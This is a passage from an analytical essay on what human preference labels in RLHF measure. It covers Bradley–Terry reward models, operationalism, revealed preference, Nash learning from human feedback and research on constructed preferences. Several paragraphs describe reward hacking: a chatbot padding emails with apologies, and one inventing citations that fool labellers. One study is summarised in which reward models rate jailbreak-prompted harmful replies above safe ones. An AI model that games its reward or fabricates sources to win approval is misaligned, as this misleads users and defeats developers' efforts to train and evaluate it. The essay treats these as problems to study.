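Many published accuracy figures are weaker evidence than these because, as *RewardBench 2* (2025) explains, some benchmarks test whether a reward model recognises a known correct answer rather than whether it predicts what people choose. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) also reports that scores on one set of benchmarks, which includes 16,000 human-labelled pairs, correlate strongly with how well later RLHF training works. The labels therefore carry information that is useful for more than predicting other labels.

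Noise can also explain why the predictions are far from perfect. Ouyang and colleagues' labellers agreed with one another 73% of the time. If every pair has a better response, and labellers are equally accurate and err independently, that agreement rate implies that each labeller picks the better response at most 84% of the time. Even a reward model that always picked the better response would then match at most 84% of individual labels.

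A second argument is that choices should be more stable when the difference in value is larger. Sun and colleagues assume this in their theory, but an experiment on consumer goods gives it some direct support. Researchers showed people 20 items one at a time in a brain scanner and recorded activity in two areas associated with value. The participants later chose between the items in pairs. Webb and colleagues report that ranking the items by this activity predicted 56% of all choices, and 83% of choices between the items furthest apart in the ranking.

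This evidence is unusually relevant because the recordings preceded any comparison, but it is weak. Webb and colleagues found a "startling degree" of measurement error, and the brain data predicted choices barely as well as price and quality ratings did. They also cite Agranov and Ortoleva (2017), who had people choose repeatedly between lotteries and found no significant relation between the estimated difference in value and how often people switched. And someone may know what a familiar product is worth to them without having a settled view of a new answer about tax law.

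Third, error alone can produce cycles. Suppose the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right, and people choose A over B 80% of the time, B over C 70% of the time, and A over C about 90% of the time. If a different labeller judges each pair, the three labels will form a cycle about 11% of the time, even though the true order is A, B, C. If the three responses are equally good, the labels will form a cycle 25% of the time. So a few cycles in a dataset are not evidence against a real quantity.

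In Sun and colleagues' model, a labeller has one bias for each response and so always ranks three responses consistently. The model can produce cycles within one person's answers only if we also assume that the labeller's biases change between comparisons.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument about AI judges in *Voting with the Graph*. They found cycles in 5–9% of cases when language models compared responses in pairs, and they attribute most of these to random error. Because their noise model assumes a true order, it shows that error could explain the cycles but doesn't rule out other causes.

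### Does a good fit show that the quantity existed?

The main objection is that a model can fit the data even when no real quantity produced them. Borsboom and colleagues accept this. Their example uses the Rasch model, a standard model of test results that applies the Bradley–Terry formula to a person's ability and a question's difficulty. If people toss coins instead of answering the questions, the results fit the model perfectly, although no ability produced them. Borsboom and colleagues also cite a proof by Suppes and Zanotti that some latent variable can account for any three yes-or-no variables that have a joint distribution. The variables always have one if a researcher records all three for the same people.

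Labellers who tossed coins would also fit the Bradley–Terry model, with the same score for every response. But nobody could predict their next choices, so the predictive success of reward models rules out pure chance. The scores could still be a useful summary of labellers' choices rather than their cause. Borsboom and colleagues contrast dominance, which supposedly causes people's answers to a questionnaire, with socioeconomic status, which researchers calculate from income, education and neighbourhood. A pay rise improves someone's status rather than resulting from it, but status can still help to predict health.

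A reward score could summarise several separate reactions without measuring a single real quantity. For example, labellers might react separately to an email's apology, tone and length, and never form an overall opinion of it. A reward model that weighted these features well would still predict many of their choices.

Defenders of the view reply with an inference to the best explanation, which is also how people argue that atoms exist. If scores predict new choices, the simplest explanation may be that the scores track something that causes those choices. Borsboom and colleagues treat a model's good fit as evidence for a latent variable, though not proof. They add that people who regard the model as only a tool for prediction cannot explain why it works.

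This reply answers the claim that nothing lies behind the labels. It is less convincing as an argument for a single quantity, since several features acting separately would also explain the predictions. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) provide an example with AI judges in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*. They estimate one underlying quality from a response's passes and failures on a rubric, then use the estimate to predict the verdict on a held-back criterion. When they ranked responses on the same criterion, a response that passed came out above one that failed 65.8% of the time, against 50% by chance. A plain average of the other verdicts did equally well. When the ranking also mixed criteria of different difficulty, the estimate did better than the average, with 79.5% against 69.3%.

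Experiments would be better evidence for this view than how well a model fits the labels. Psychologists cannot lower a person's intelligence and test them again, but a researcher can easily remove the apology from an email. If the email has a single value, removing the apology should lower that value by a fixed amount, and that amount should predict how much worse the email does in comparisons with every alternative, including very different ones.

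### Repeated, reworded and reordered questions

The view also predicts how often labellers will change their answers when asked the same question again. If a labeller's errors are independent each time and the labeller picks the polite email with probability p, the chance of a different answer the second time is 2p(1 − p). This is 32% when p is 0.8 and 2% when p is 0.99. Most switches should therefore involve close pairs, and switches from A to B should be as common as switches from B to A. If labellers instead have fixed biases, as in Sun and colleagues' second assumption, an 80–20 split only reflects differences between people, so nobody should switch. The test is hard to interpret because people may repeat an answer they remember giving. Psychometricians avoid this problem in theory by imagining that the person is brainwashed between sessions.

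Rewording the question should not change which response has the higher value, as long as the new question asks about the same attribute. A confusing question may add noise and pull an 80–20 vote towards 50–50, but it should not reverse the vote to 20–80. "Which is more helpful?" and "Which is more honest?" ask about different attributes, so different answers to them are consistent with the view. Thurstone's first requirement for the method was to specify the attribute. Researchers therefore need to decide in advance which questions count as equivalent. Otherwise, they could explain away any reversal by saying the attribute had changed.

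The order of presentation can have a limited effect under this view. Suppose labellers favour whichever response they see first by 0.3 on the log-odds scale, and the polite email's true lead over the rude one is 1. The polite email will win 79% of the time when shown first and 67% when shown second. Averaging the two log-odds, 1.3 and 0.7, recovers the true lead. If the true lead were only 0.2, the polite email would win 62% of the time when shown first and 48% when shown second, so the majority would flip. Such reversals between nearly equal responses are consistent with the view, but it would be strong evidence against the view if swapping the order regularly overturned large majorities.

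## The view that labels define the target

A developer can use preference labels without assuming that responses have a value independent of the labels. On the view that labels define the target, "preferred" means "picked under this procedure", much as "passed" means "scored at least 50" once examiners have set the pass mark. If 73% of labellers pick a polite email to a professor over a rude one, then on this view there is no further fact about which email is better.

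The physicist P. W. Bridgman made operational definitions of this kind famous in *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927), where he wrote that "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations". The philosopher Hasok Chang, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), traces the idea partly to Bridgman's laboratory work. Bridgman produced pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone before him, and all the known gauges broke down. He had to invent a series of new ones, which made him think hard about what a quantity is when nobody can measure it.

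Bridgman's main example was length. People measure a field with a rod and the distance to the Moon by timing light. Bridgman held that these are strictly two concepts and should have two names. He allowed one name if both methods give the same numbers wherever both can be used, but only as a practical convenience. He also wanted every detail of an operation specified, because any of them might matter. For example, he asked whether someone measuring a moving street car should jump on from behind with the metre stick or let the car pick them up in front.

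A developer who followed Bridgman would specify the instructions, the pool of labellers, the time allowed and the model that wrote the responses. All of these would be part of what "preferred" means.

### Revealed preference

Economists have a similar view, called revealed preference theory. *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024) traces it to a 1938 paper by Paul Samuelson, who wanted to rid economics of utility because most economists thought nobody could measure it. Samuelson tried to derive the laws of consumer demand from consistency conditions on choices alone. Hendrik Houthakker completed the derivation in 1950, and in 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to construct a utility function from a finite record of choices. Economists now use such functions to predict choices in new situations, which is also what a reward model does.

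Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, defends the view that a preference is only a re-description of what someone chooses or would choose. People choose out of habit, impulse, obligation or careful thought, and a theory that ignores these causes can cover all such choices. The view suits preference labels because the database stores the same triplet whether a labeller checks the facts or goes by tone.

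Thoma also argues that the preferences in decision theory are too detailed to be ordinary mental states. Someone might drink coffee on most days for its taste but tea before an important meeting to stay calm. To treat these choices as consistent, a decision theorist has to rank options such as "coffee on a day with an important meeting". Few people form an attitude to anything so specific before they choose. The options a reward model scores are even more specific, because each is one exact wording of an answer to one prompt.

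Critics object that choices reveal preferences only in combination with beliefs. Beck repeats Thoma's example of Sam, who eats a spoonful of wasabi thinking it is avocado. Anyone who infers that Sam likes wasabi will probably predict Sam's next meal wrongly. Thoma answers that we should describe the options as the person sees them, so that Sam chose something that looked like avocado. Beck replies that we must then decide which of Sam's beliefs to include in the description. To decide, we have to find out which features motivate Sam, but the theory was supposed to avoid appealing to motives.

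This objection matters for RLHF. If a labeller picks an answer because they believe its invented citation is real, a defender of the view that labels define the target can say that the labeller preferred an answer that seemed well sourced. But the reward model receives only the text and the label, so it may learn to reward invented citations.

A second objection is that if a preference is just a choice, it cannot explain that choice. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, answers that defenders should reject the view of explanation behind this objection and adopt one on which explaining means unifying. Beck instead treats preferences as whatever internal process produces the pattern of choices. This keeps preferences as causes of choices and leaves the details of the process open. That may be the better position for economists, but developers mostly need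 to predict choices, so the lack of an explanation matters less to them.

### What the labels contain

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, give the view a technical form, although they don't argue for operationalism. They start from the stored triplets and make no assumption about how these arose. The triplets determine what they call the conditional preference distribution. For any two responses to a prompt, it is the share of their comparisons that each one won:

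P(A over B) = P(A wins, B loses) / [P(A wins, B loses) + P(B wins, A loses)]

If the polite email beat the rude one 60 times and lost 20 times, the value is 75%. This number can be calculated whether the labels came from people, an AI system or coin tosses.

A Bradley–Terry score, by contrast, exists only for some datasets. Pukdee and colleagues prove that one exists exactly when every response can have a positive number h such that, for each pair in the data,

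P(A wins, B loses) / P(B wins, A loses) = h(A) / h(B)

The score is then the logarithm of h. When labellers have compared every pair, this is the product rule in another form.

One way of producing triplets always satisfies the condition. Suppose somebody draws each winner from one distribution, p₊, and each loser independently from another, p₋. The probability that A wins and B loses is then proportional to p₊(A) × p₋(B), and the probability of the reverse is proportional to p₊(B) × p₋(A). Dividing the first by the second gives

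[p₊(A) / p₋(A)] / [p₊(B) / p₋(B)]

so h is p₊/p₋ and the score is log(p₊/p₋). It measures how much more common a response is among winners than among losers. Suppose the winners are 60% polite emails, 30% terse and 10% rude, while the losers are 20% polite, 30% terse and 50% rude. The scores are log 3, or 1.10, for the polite email, 0 for the terse one and log 0.2, or −1.61, for the rude one. The odds of polite over rude are 15 to 1.

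A developer can create preference data without comparing any responses, by having a large model write all the winners and a small model independently write all the losers. Human labellers, by contrast, normally see both responses before choosing a winner. The Bradley–Terry model fits the developer's data perfectly, and the score measures how much likelier the large model is to write a given response than the small one is. The procedure alone defines that quantity, since nobody has judged the responses. Pukdee and colleagues also prove the converse, that any choice probabilities that fit the Bradley–Terry model could have come from independent draws of this kind. They warn that the Bradley–Terry model may fit badly when someone makes the winner by editing the loser, because the two are then not independent.

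### Why the mix of pairs matters

When no exact score exists, training still produces one. Pukdee and colleagues show that the usual loss equals a constant plus a multiple of

the average, over the pairs compared, of KL(P in the data ‖ P from the scores)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how poorly one probability distribution approximates another, and is zero when they are equal. Training finds the Bradley–Terry model closest to the data by this measure, which is called the projection of the data onto the Bradley–Terry family. It weights each pair by how often labellers compared it.

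Pukdee and colleagues tested this with two artificial sets of choice probabilities. The first followed the Bradley–Terry model, and the second did not but had the same closest Bradley–Terry model. With about 131,000 triplets, training came close to the same scores for both sets. The predicted probabilities were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points for the first set and 6.6 for the second, and more data cannot remove all of the second error.

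The earlier votes of 80% for A over B, 70% for B over C and 75% for A over C, which no scores fit exactly, show how much the weighting can matter. Suppose a developer collects a large number of labels in one of three mixes, and sets C's score to zero:

| Share of comparisons: A–B, B–C, A–C | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| one third each | 1.52 | 0.53 | 0 |
| 48%, 4%, 48% | 1.20 | −0.08 | 0 |
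| 48%, 48%, 4% | 2.11 | 0.79 | 0 |

People's choices are the same in every row, yet A's lead over C ranges from 1.20 to 2.11, and C scores higher than B in the second row. The best-fitting scores must correctly predict each response's total number of wins. In 1,000 comparisons with the second mix, B wins 124 times (96 against A and 28 against C) and C wins 132 times (120 against A and 12 against B). B and C are compared with A equally often, so C's larger total gives it the higher score, even though 70% of people prefer B when they see the two together.

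Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) prove in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* that whenever the Bradley–Terry model cannot match the choice probabilities exactly, some change in how often each response appears will change the scores. The responses usually come from the language model in training, so their frequencies shift as that model improves, and a reward model from one round of RLHF may not suit the next.

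On the view that labels define the target, the mix of comparisons is one more detail of the operation, so none of the three rows is the right one. But few people who say that B is better than C mean that B does better in a particular mix of comparisons.

### What the fit does with hidden differences

An 80–20 split in votes can occur because every labeller is unsure or because two groups of labellers firmly disagree. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study how reward models handle such differences. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a label but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the labeller's identity or the instructions they were following.

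If every pair is equally likely to come up and labels are unlimited, the fitted scores rank responses by their average share of the vote against all the alternatives. This ranking, known as the Borda count after a voting rule, can contradict majority opinion. Suppose 90% of people prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C, and 55% prefer B to C. B's average share is 32.5% and C's is 42.5%, so C scores higher than B even though most people prefer B to C.

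The Borda count can also differ from average benefit. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a company trains a college admissions chatbot on its customers' feedback. Most customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of customers each lose 1 unit of benefit from reading about it and the other 20% each gain 10. Customers gain 1.2 units on average, but they vote 80 to 20 against the information, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

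If the grant information were worth only 2 units to the low-income students, the average effect would be a loss of 0.4, but the vote would still be 80 to 20. Because the comparisons are the same in both cases, Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can recover average utility from comparisons alone in every case, even with unlimited data. However, if hidden context adds independent noise with the same distribution to every response, the scores rank responses by average utility. The view that labels are noisy readings assumes something close to this.

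Voting theorists have long known that the Borda count rewards dishonest voting. A labeller who wants A to come first can help it by voting against its strongest rival in every comparison, even when the rival is plainly better.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested a case where the hidden context was the instructions given to labelers. In a public dataset from Anthropic, some labels record which response is more helpful and others which is less harmful. The researchers trained reward models on each set of labels and on both together, then measured how often each model scored a harmful response to a trick prompt, or jailbreak, above a safe one. The rate was 52.4% for the helpfulness labels, 3.7% for the harmlessness labels and 25.1% for both together. When the researchers instead estimated a range of scores for each response and judged it by the low end, the combined rate fell to 13.4%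 in one version of the method.

A strict operationalist could say that the combined labels define a third kind of preference and that the model made no mistake in learning it. However, neither group of labellers was told to judge by that standard, and the developer probably did not want it.

### Nash learning

If choice probabilities are the target, there is little reason to convert them into scores that may not fit them. Munos and colleagues propose Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a preference model instead of a reward model. Given a prompt and two responses, a preference model estimates how often people would pick the first. It can represent any pattern of votes, including cycles. With unlimited data and a perfect fit, its estimates do not depend on which pairs labellers compared most often.

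A preference model gives no response a score of its own to maximise. Munos and colleagues therefore treat training as a game between two language models, each of which tries to write the response people would pick. The aim is a model that wins at least half the time against any opponent:

best model = the π that maximises the minimum, over all opponents π′, of P(π over π′)

In game theory, two players using this strategy are at a Nash equilibrium, because neither can do better by changing.

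One of their examples has three types of people and three responses. Each type has a preference about only one pair of responses. The first type prefers B to A, the second A to C, and the third C to B. If the types are 30%, 35% and 35% of the population, a reward model fitted to equally many comparisons of each pair scores A slightly above the others, and a chatbot that maximises this score always gives A. If the first type were slightly more common than the other two, the chatbot would always give B. The Nash solution gives A and B 35% of the time each and C 30% of the time, and these shares change only gradually as the mix of types changes. Whether that is better depends on the request. Variety is welcome when people ask for a story about frogs, but a student asking about a deadline probably wants the same answer as everyone else.

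The two methods can disagree even when the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right. In another of their examples, A scores 0, B scores log 9 and C scores log 2, but the chatbot is constrained to give A twice as often as B. Giving A two-thirds of the time and B one-third averages 0.73, compared with 0.69 for always giving C. Yet people would pick C over that mixture 50.5% of the time. The highest average score and being picked most often are therefore different targets, and the labels don't determine which one to pursue.

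Munos and colleagues tried the method on summarising text. The best version beat a model trained with standard RLHF in about 60% of comparisons, but the judge was an AI system, and the researchers caution that this is not a fair comparison of the two methods.

### Can a procedure be wrong?

If every measurement procedure defines its own concept, then every procedure is automatically valid, a point that Chang credits the philosopher Donald Gillies with emphasising. Two procedures also can never disagree about the same thing, because they measure different concepts. Ouyang and colleagues changed their labellers' instructions between training and evaluation. If that change led a labeller to reverse a choice, a strict operationalist would say that the labeller preferred each answer in a different sense.

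That description is reasonable for a deliberate change of instructions, but less convincing when the difference is accidental, as it may have been between the two firms that supplied labels for HelpSteer3. A strict operationalist recognizes no common quantity that either firm could have got wrong. The philosopher Carl Hempel objected that Bridgman's approach would produce endless concepts of length and temperature, when the aim of science is a simple and unified account. Preference research would accumulate concepts even faster, since each change of wording would create a new one.

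Developers also complain of reward hacking, in which a language model gets high rewards without doing what its developers intended. Suppose a reward model scores emails higher the more apologies they contain, and a chatbot trained on those scores starts writing emails with fifteen. If the reward model's score defined what is better, these would be the best emails. Calling this reward hacking seems to presuppose a target other than the scores.

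A defender can answer that the labels define the target and the reward model only predicts them. No labeller has seen an email with fifteen apologies. If labellers saw one next to an ordinary email under the same procedure, they would presumably reject it, so the reward model has made an error by the procedure's own standard. This is a good reply, and a developer can test it by collecting labels on the new outputs. It goes beyond Bridgman's slogan because it relies on choices nobody has made yet, but Thoma's definition of preference already includes hypothetical choices. Nash learning has the same problem, because its preference model can also be wrong about responses unlike those in its training data.

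The reply works less well when the new outputs would fool labellers too. If a chatbot learns to invent citations that labellers accept, new labels collected the same way will favour the invented citations. A developer who still calls this exploitation must mean that labellers would choose differently if they had more time or checked the sources. A defender of the view can redefine the target using this more careful procedure. But the developer surely wants that procedure because it measures the same thing better, and a strict operationalist cannot say that it does.

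### Chang's milder version

Bridgman later admitted that he had gone too far in equating meanings with operations. Chang keeps the demand for definite operations but holds that they supply only part of a concept's meaning. A procedure is valid if its results fit with the concept's other uses, so it can be wrong even when nobody has a better instrument or an established theory.

Chang's example is the potter Josiah Wedgwood, who wanted to measure the heat of his kilns in the 18th century. Mercury would have boiled at those temperatures, so he measured how much pieces of clay shrank. At first his scale had no connection to any other, and a strict operationalist should have been content with that. But everyone, including Wedgwood, wanted to know what the readings meant in ordinary degrees. He used the expansion of silver to link his scale to Fahrenheit and got 21,877°F for one furnace.

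The chemist John Frederic Daniell later attacked some of Wedgwood's figures. They put the melting point of silver at four and a half times the temperature of a visible red heat, but anyone who worked with silver crucibles knew that silver melts soon after it glows bright red, without much more fuel or air. Daniell relied on practical knowledge of fires and melting, which already connected kiln heat with everyday temperature.

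"Helpful" has similar connections. If labellers consistently favoured emails that led professors to refuse extensions, or medical answers that patients misunderstood, people would have grounds to doubt the labelling procedure, even if they didn't believe in an inner value that the labellers had failed to report. This version of the view explains what is wrong with convincing fake citations, because calling an answer "helpful" when it sends a student to a book that doesn't exist conflicts with nearly every other use of the word. It is more plausible, but it gives up the claim that there is nothing further to discover once labellers have voted.

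### What the view predicts

An operational definition needs a procedure that gives a stable result. If 80% of a large pool of labellers would pick the polite email, then in 19 out of 20 random samples of 1,000 labellers, between about 77.5% and 82.5% should pick it. Large unexplained swings would be a problem even on Bridgman's view, because the procedure would not define a particular number. Individual labellers can change their minds, since only the overall share matters.

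The view also implies that reward scores should change with the mix of pairs compared, unless the choice probabilities satisfy the product rule. This follows from the mathematics, so anyone who thinks labels are noisy readings of a real quantity must accept it too.

The two views differ over what to expect when the procedure changes. If labels are readings of a real quantity, then comparisons, ratings and reworded questions about the same attribute should mostly agree. Strict operationalism allows them to agree but gives no reason to expect it, so regular agreement would be a coincidence. In Chang's version, agreement is a reason to use one concept across several procedures, and disagreement is a reason to look for a fault in one of them.

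The strict view is hard to refute because it makes so few predictions. Even if swapping the order in which two responses are shown regularly reversed large majority preferences, a strict operationalist would only conclude that each order defines its own preference.

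## The view that the question creates the preference

Many psychologists argue that people often have no preference between two options until somebody asks, and then form one, called a constructed preference, from whatever the question brings to mind. Unlike strict operationalism, this view makes a claim about what goes on in a labeller's head. A labeller comparing two emails to a professor may never have considered how much politeness is worth compared with brevity. Their choice could then depend on the instructions, what each email is compared with, or the task they did a minute earlier.

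In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), Slovic thinks the research favours the view that the question creates the preference, at least for choices between important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar options, such as jobs, homes and surgical treatments. He opens with a joke about three baseball umpires, taken from Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler. The first umpire calls pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says, "They ain't nothing till I call them." The third umpire represents the view Slovic favours, while the first represents the view that labels are noisy readings of a real quantity.

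### Preference reversals

Much of this research uses simple bets. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, asked 173 male students to choose between imaginary bets such as these:

- a safe bet, with a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1
- a long shot, with a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2

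The two bets are worth almost the same on average, $3.95 and $3.94. About an hour after choosing, the students saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. Anyone who prefers the safe bet should ask more for it. Yet 127 of the students (73%) asked more for the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet. They were not indifferent between the bets, since they rated the strength of their preferences at about 3 on average on a four-point scale, whether or not they later reversed those preferences.

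Random error cannot explain this pattern. Suppose each student truly prefers one bet in each pair but sometimes misreports which. If errors are equally common in choosing and pricing, students should choose the long shot but ask more for the safe bet as often as they choose the safe bet but ask more for the long shot. The first happened in 3.1% of cases and the second in 42.5%. Lichtenstein and Slovic also allowed the two tasks to have different error rates. If p is the probability of truly preferring the safe bet, fitting the data would then require p(1 − p) to be 0.295, which is impossible because p(1 − p) is never more than 0.25.

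Their explanation is that people setting a price start from the amount they could win and don't lower it enough to allow for the odds, while people choosing between bets have no such starting point. On average, students priced the long shots $3.56 above their expected value and the safe bets 7 cents below. A second experiment, with 49 pairs of bets, supports this account. The size of the possible loss affected only choices, and the size of the possible win affected only prices.

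In a third experiment, 14 students played the bets for real money and made each decision three times, with reminders of their earlier answers. Eleven still reversed at least some of their preferences. Lichtenstein and Slovic released part of an interview with a student who chose a safe bet over a long shot all three times. His final prices were 400 points for the safe bet and 550 for the long shot. An experimenter could sell him the long shot for 550, swap it for the safe bet he prefers, and buy that back for 400, leaving him 150 points poorer and with neither bet.

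The experimenters pointed out the inconsistency to all 11 students. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, three changed one only after hearing how they could lose points this way, and two refused to change any. Another student said that his valuation of the long shot "changed because it wasn't being compared with something". If labellers are like him, a side-by-side comparison could affect their opinion of a response as well as record it.

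Slovic reports that the economists David Grether and Charles Plott listed 13 possible flaws in the research, including that psychologists had run it, and designed a study in 1979 to avoid them. The reversals still occurred. They also appeared on the floor of a Las Vegas casino, where 87% of the people who chose the safe bet in a typical pair asked a higher price for the long shot.

### What reversals imply for comparisons

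Slovic compares choosing to weighing objects against each other on a pan balance, and pricing to weighing them one at a time on a scale. Both methods put objects in the same order of weight. The corresponding requirement for preferences, procedure invariance, is that equivalent ways of asking must give the same preference. Preference reversals violate this requirement.

A reversal could also mean that people's choices are inconsistent with one another. Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman tested this in 1990 by adding a sum of cash between a person's two prices. Suppose someone chooses the safe bet over the long shot but prices the safe bet at $3.80 and the long shot at $6. They are then asked to choose between each bet and $5. If they take the long shot over $5, and $5 over the safe bet, their choices form a cycle. If they take $5 over the long shot, they have accepted less than their asking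 price. Only 10% of reversals involved a cycle, while the other 90% came from a mismatch between choosing and pricing, most often because people had overpriced the long shot.

Loomes and Pogrebna (2017), in *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*, reached a similar conclusion using a method that allows for random variation. They inferred what each bet was worth to a person from repeated choices between the bet and various sums of money. Most people's choices satisfied weak stochastic transitivity, and the reversals largely disappeared. When the same people stated their prices directly, the reversals were as strong as usual.

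These results are partly reassuring for RLHF, which relies on choices rather than prices, because choices can be orderly even when prices contradict them. But orderly choices may only show that people use the same method each time they choose, and that method may give some features too much weight. In one of Slovic's examples, 67% of people chose a road safety programme that saved more lives over one that saved fewer at a lower cost per life. Other people saw the same programmes with one figure missing and filled in the number that would make the two equally attractive. Their answers implied that only 4% would choose the programme that saved more lives.

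Slovic's explanation is that choosing leads people to look for a reason, and the most important feature provides an easy one. The labellers for HelpSteer3 had to justify each choice in writing, which might strengthen this tendency. The strongest part of the case for construction is that neither the 67% nor the 4% is clearly the true level of support. Both come from people's considered answers, so neither can be used to correct the other in the way an accurate thermometer can be used to correct a biased one.

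### Answers without opinions

In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), Converse studied Americans who answered the same political questions several times, about two years apart. On a typical question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if they had answered at random.

Converse thought that some people had firm opinions and the rest answered more or less at random. In the simplest version of this model, a 65% repeat rate means that 30% of people have an opinion and 70% toss coins, since half of the coin tossers will repeat their answer by chance. A quarter of the coin tossers, or 17.5% of everybody, would give the same answer three times. Researchers could estimate how many of these consistent coin tossers there were, but could not tell which consistent answers reflected real opinions. Social scientists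 call answers with no opinion behind them non-attitudes.

Converse's evidence was that people's first answers predicted their third answers as well as their second answers did. If people had been changing their minds gradually, the older answers should have been worse predictors. Answers to one question, about the roles of government and private business in areas such as housing and electricity, fitted his model almost perfectly. He estimated that fewer than 20% of the electorate had a real opinion on it.

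Critics replied that people have stable attitudes but struggle to express them when questions are vague. This explanation fits the same pattern, because a fixed attitude reported with fresh error each time would also make the first and second answers equally good predictors of the third. Converse's better evidence against it is that people who had brought up a subject themselves elsewhere in the interview gave much more stable answers to the standard question about it. The wording was clear enough for people who cared, so reliability depends on who is answering as well as on the question. Similarly, a label on an answer about tax law may be more reliable from an accountant than from someone who has never filed a tax return.

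### Answers as samples of competing considerations

In *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, the political scientists Zaller and Feldman (1992) reject both explanations. They think unstable answers usually come from people with several conflicting opinions, rather than none or one. In May, a teacher in their study strongly favoured more government spending because schools were in crisis. In June, the same teacher wanted cuts because government was too big, and didn't mention schools.

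Their model assumes that most people hold considerations on both sides of most issues, and that they answer a question by averaging the considerations that come to mind at that moment. It also assumes that which ones come to mind is partly random, but that people are more likely to recall those they have thought about recently. In a Cold War experiment, 37% of Americans were willing to let communist reporters into the United States, compared with 73% when interviewers first asked whether American reporters should be allowed into Russia.

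Zaller and Feldman also tested the first assumption by having people talk about the issues before answering. On each of three issues, about 75% of respondents expressed some conflict or ambivalence. This is good evidence that people have mixed feelings, although the request to stop and think may have produced some of the doubts.

Suppose a labeller has four considerations about the emails to the professor. Three favour the polite email, and one, brevity, favours the terse one. If a single consideration comes to mind at random, the labeller picks the polite email 75% of the time. If the labeller thinks for longer and goes with the majority of three random draws, this rises to 84%. The gap between the Bradley–Terry scores grows from 1.10 to 1.69, although the emails and the labeller's values are the same. If the instructions have just mentioned brevity, so that it comes to mind half the time,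 a labeller who relies on one consideration picks each email equally often.

Someone who thinks preference is a real quantity could say that the balance of all four considerations is the labeller's true preference, and that the random draw of considerations only adds noise. This works if each consideration has a fixed chance of coming to mind. If the chances depend on the wording, collecting more labels with the same wording will only give a more precise estimate of that wording's effect.

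### Are the labels preferences?

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) apply this research to RLHF in *Position*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML. They argue that developers assume three things: that labellers have preferences, that the task captures them, and that combining labels recovers the truth when people disagree. Many researchers now question the third assumption and look for ways to represent disagreement instead of averaging it away. Ghafouri and colleagues say that the first two assumptions have to be settled before the third. There is no point in training a personalised reward model for the labellers who chose the less popular response if most of them had no preference and clicked at random.

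They distinguish four kinds of response:

| Kind of response | Example | Information about values | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | A labeller has no view on two greetings but must pick one | None | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | A labeller picks the polite email because the last task was about manners | Weak | Ask in a better way and interpret the answer cautiously |
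| Measurement artifact | A labeller misreads the task | None | Fix the task or screen labellers |
| Genuine preference | A labeller picks the polite email whenever and however somebody asks | Strong | Train on it and represent disagreement between people |

To tell these apart, they recommend repeating questions, rewording them, changing the order of the responses and checking whether a labeller takes consistent positions on related items. They find many inconsistencies in their experiments, which use ratings rather than comparisons. But these checks cannot identify a labeller who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" when the developer meant "emotionally supportive". That labeller has a genuine preference about the wrong attribute. To detect this, researchers would have to interview labellers about what they think the word means, or test statistically whether different groups interpret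 it differently.

The distinction between non-attitudes and constructed preferences is the weakest part of the scheme. Ghafouri and colleagues call an unstable answer a non-attitude if the content gives no plausible basis for a preference, and a constructed preference if there are several reasonable ways to judge the content. The researcher therefore has to decide what a labeller could plausibly care about, and some people may well care how a chatbot greets them.

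Their position is also milder than the third umpire's. They accept that many RLHF tasks involve clear differences in quality, where labellers probably have stable preferences and the usual assumptions work reasonably well. They worry most about value-laden questions, such as whether a response is harmful or politically neutral.

### What a 75% preference might mean

Random utility theory provides a good reply to this view. If a labeller picks A over B in 75% of contexts, that is a weak preference for A, and the Bradley–Terry model represents it as a gap of 1.10 between the scores of A and B. The calculation is the same whether the labeller had this preference all along or constructs it each time.

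Ghafouri and colleagues agree that this is often the right way to treat constructed preferences. Their objection is that random utility doesn't separate a weak preference from no preference, or from sensitivity to things a model should not learn. For example, A could get 75% of the labels in any of these ways:

- Every labeller leans towards A and picks it 75% of the time, however the developer words the question.
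- Half the labellers always prefer A, and the other half have no preference and toss a coin.
- Every labeller picks A under three equivalent wordings and B under a fourth, and the developer uses all four equally often.

The fitted gap is 1.10 in all three cases, but it describes a weak preference only in the first. In the second, it understates how strongly some people prefer A and implies that others have a preference when they have none. In the third, the developer could get any result from 0% to 100% by changing how often each wording appears.

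A statistician could add separate terms to the noise model for each labeller and each wording. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the four kinds of response need different treatments, not one noise model with more parameters. This isn't fully convincing, since the extra terms could help a developer decide which treatment to use. But estimating them requires repeated and reworded questions, and Ghafouri and colleagues point out that widely used datasets rarely contain two judgments of the same response by the same person. Even with perfect data, a developer would have to decide which wording's answers to use. That is easy if one wording is confusing, but much harder if each draws attention to something people reasonably care about.

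### Can experience settle preferences?

Some economists think people give unstable answers because they lack experience with the task. Plott, who had tried to eliminate preference reversals in 1979, later proposed the discovered preference hypothesis in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). According to this hypothesis, people have coherent preferences but make mistakes, including reversals, in unfamiliar tasks. With enough practice and good enough incentives, their choices come to reflect what they really want.

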